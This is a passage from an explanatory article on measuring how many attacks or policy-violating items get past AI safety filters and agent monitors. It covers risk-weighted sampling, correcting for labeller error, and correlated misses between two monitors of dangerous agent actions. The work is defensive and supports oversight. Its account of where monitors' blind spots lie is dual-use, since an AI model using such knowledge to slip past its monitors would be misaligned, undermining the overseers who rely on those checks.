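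A filter's own scores could be a particularly bad guide to its misses. The attacks that Biswas's detectors missed had average scores of 1% or less, so a tester who sampled mostly high-scoring inputs would seldom select them. Any missed attack that was selected would have a very large weight and could dominate the estimate.

A different kind of guardrail may be a better guide to which inputs to label. Suppose one flags 10,000 of the passed inputs, including eight of the 10 missed attacks. If the tester labels half of the flagged inputs, the sample should contain about four attacks, each representing two. The other two attacks are joint misses, among the roughly 980,000 inputs that neither guardrail flagged. The tester should still sample those inputs, or the estimate will leave out the joint misses.

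*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that follows this principle. Each day, the system estimates the share of views that went to policy-violating content. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant lets even an item with a risk score near zero enter the sample. The risk score affects only the selection, and a language model then labels each sampled item.

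### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

Labellers make mistakes too, and their false positives distort measured prevalence especially when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which the prevalence and the labeller's false-positive rate are both 0.1%. Among 100,000 views, 100 are of violating content. The labeller flags all of these and about 100 of the other 99,900, so about half of the measured violations are false and the measured prevalence is nearly twice the true one. If the labeller missed 10% of violations, the measured prevalence would fall by only a tenth of the true value.

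If the tester knows the labeller's recall r and false-positive rate f, a correction is available:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). With 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, a true prevalence of 0.1% gives a measured prevalence of 0.19%, and the adjustment corrects this back to 0.1%.

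The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of r and f. If a tester checks the labeller on 3,000 harmless items and finds three false positives, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.29%. At the upper end, the corrected prevalence would be negative. Lewis and Torgerson note that an impossible result like this shows that the assumed error rates are wrong for the population.

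The same labeller would make a filter's recall look far worse than it is. If it labelled all 989,911 passed inputs in the example, it would mark about 990 harmless ones as missed attacks, along with the real ones. The filter's recall would seem to be about 8% instead of 90%. Carefully reviewing everything the labeller marks as an attack a second time would remove most of these errors, with far less work than reviewing every input.

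The tester also has to measure the labeller's error rates on items representative of those it will label. Dobi and colleagues use subsamples drawn in the same way as the main sample, because the labeller may do worse on risky or widely viewed content. Harmless inputs that a filter passed are a poor substitute for harmless inputs that it blocked. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that 39–58% of alarms from several agent monitors were false. They argue that the safe runs a monitor accepts may not represent the safe runs it flags.

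The same problem affects the labeller's recall. Suppose a tester uses Haiku to find the dangerous actions that Opus missed in Yang's study, and assumes it makes no false positives. Haiku caught 94% of the actions that Opus caught, so the tester might use 94% as its recall. But Haiku caught only 30 of the 59 actions that Opus missed. Dividing 30 by 0.94, the tester would estimate 32 misses, little more than half the true number. To avoid this, the tester needs a labeller that does not tend to miss the same actions as the filter, such as a person who can see what the user asked for and what the agent was allowed to do.
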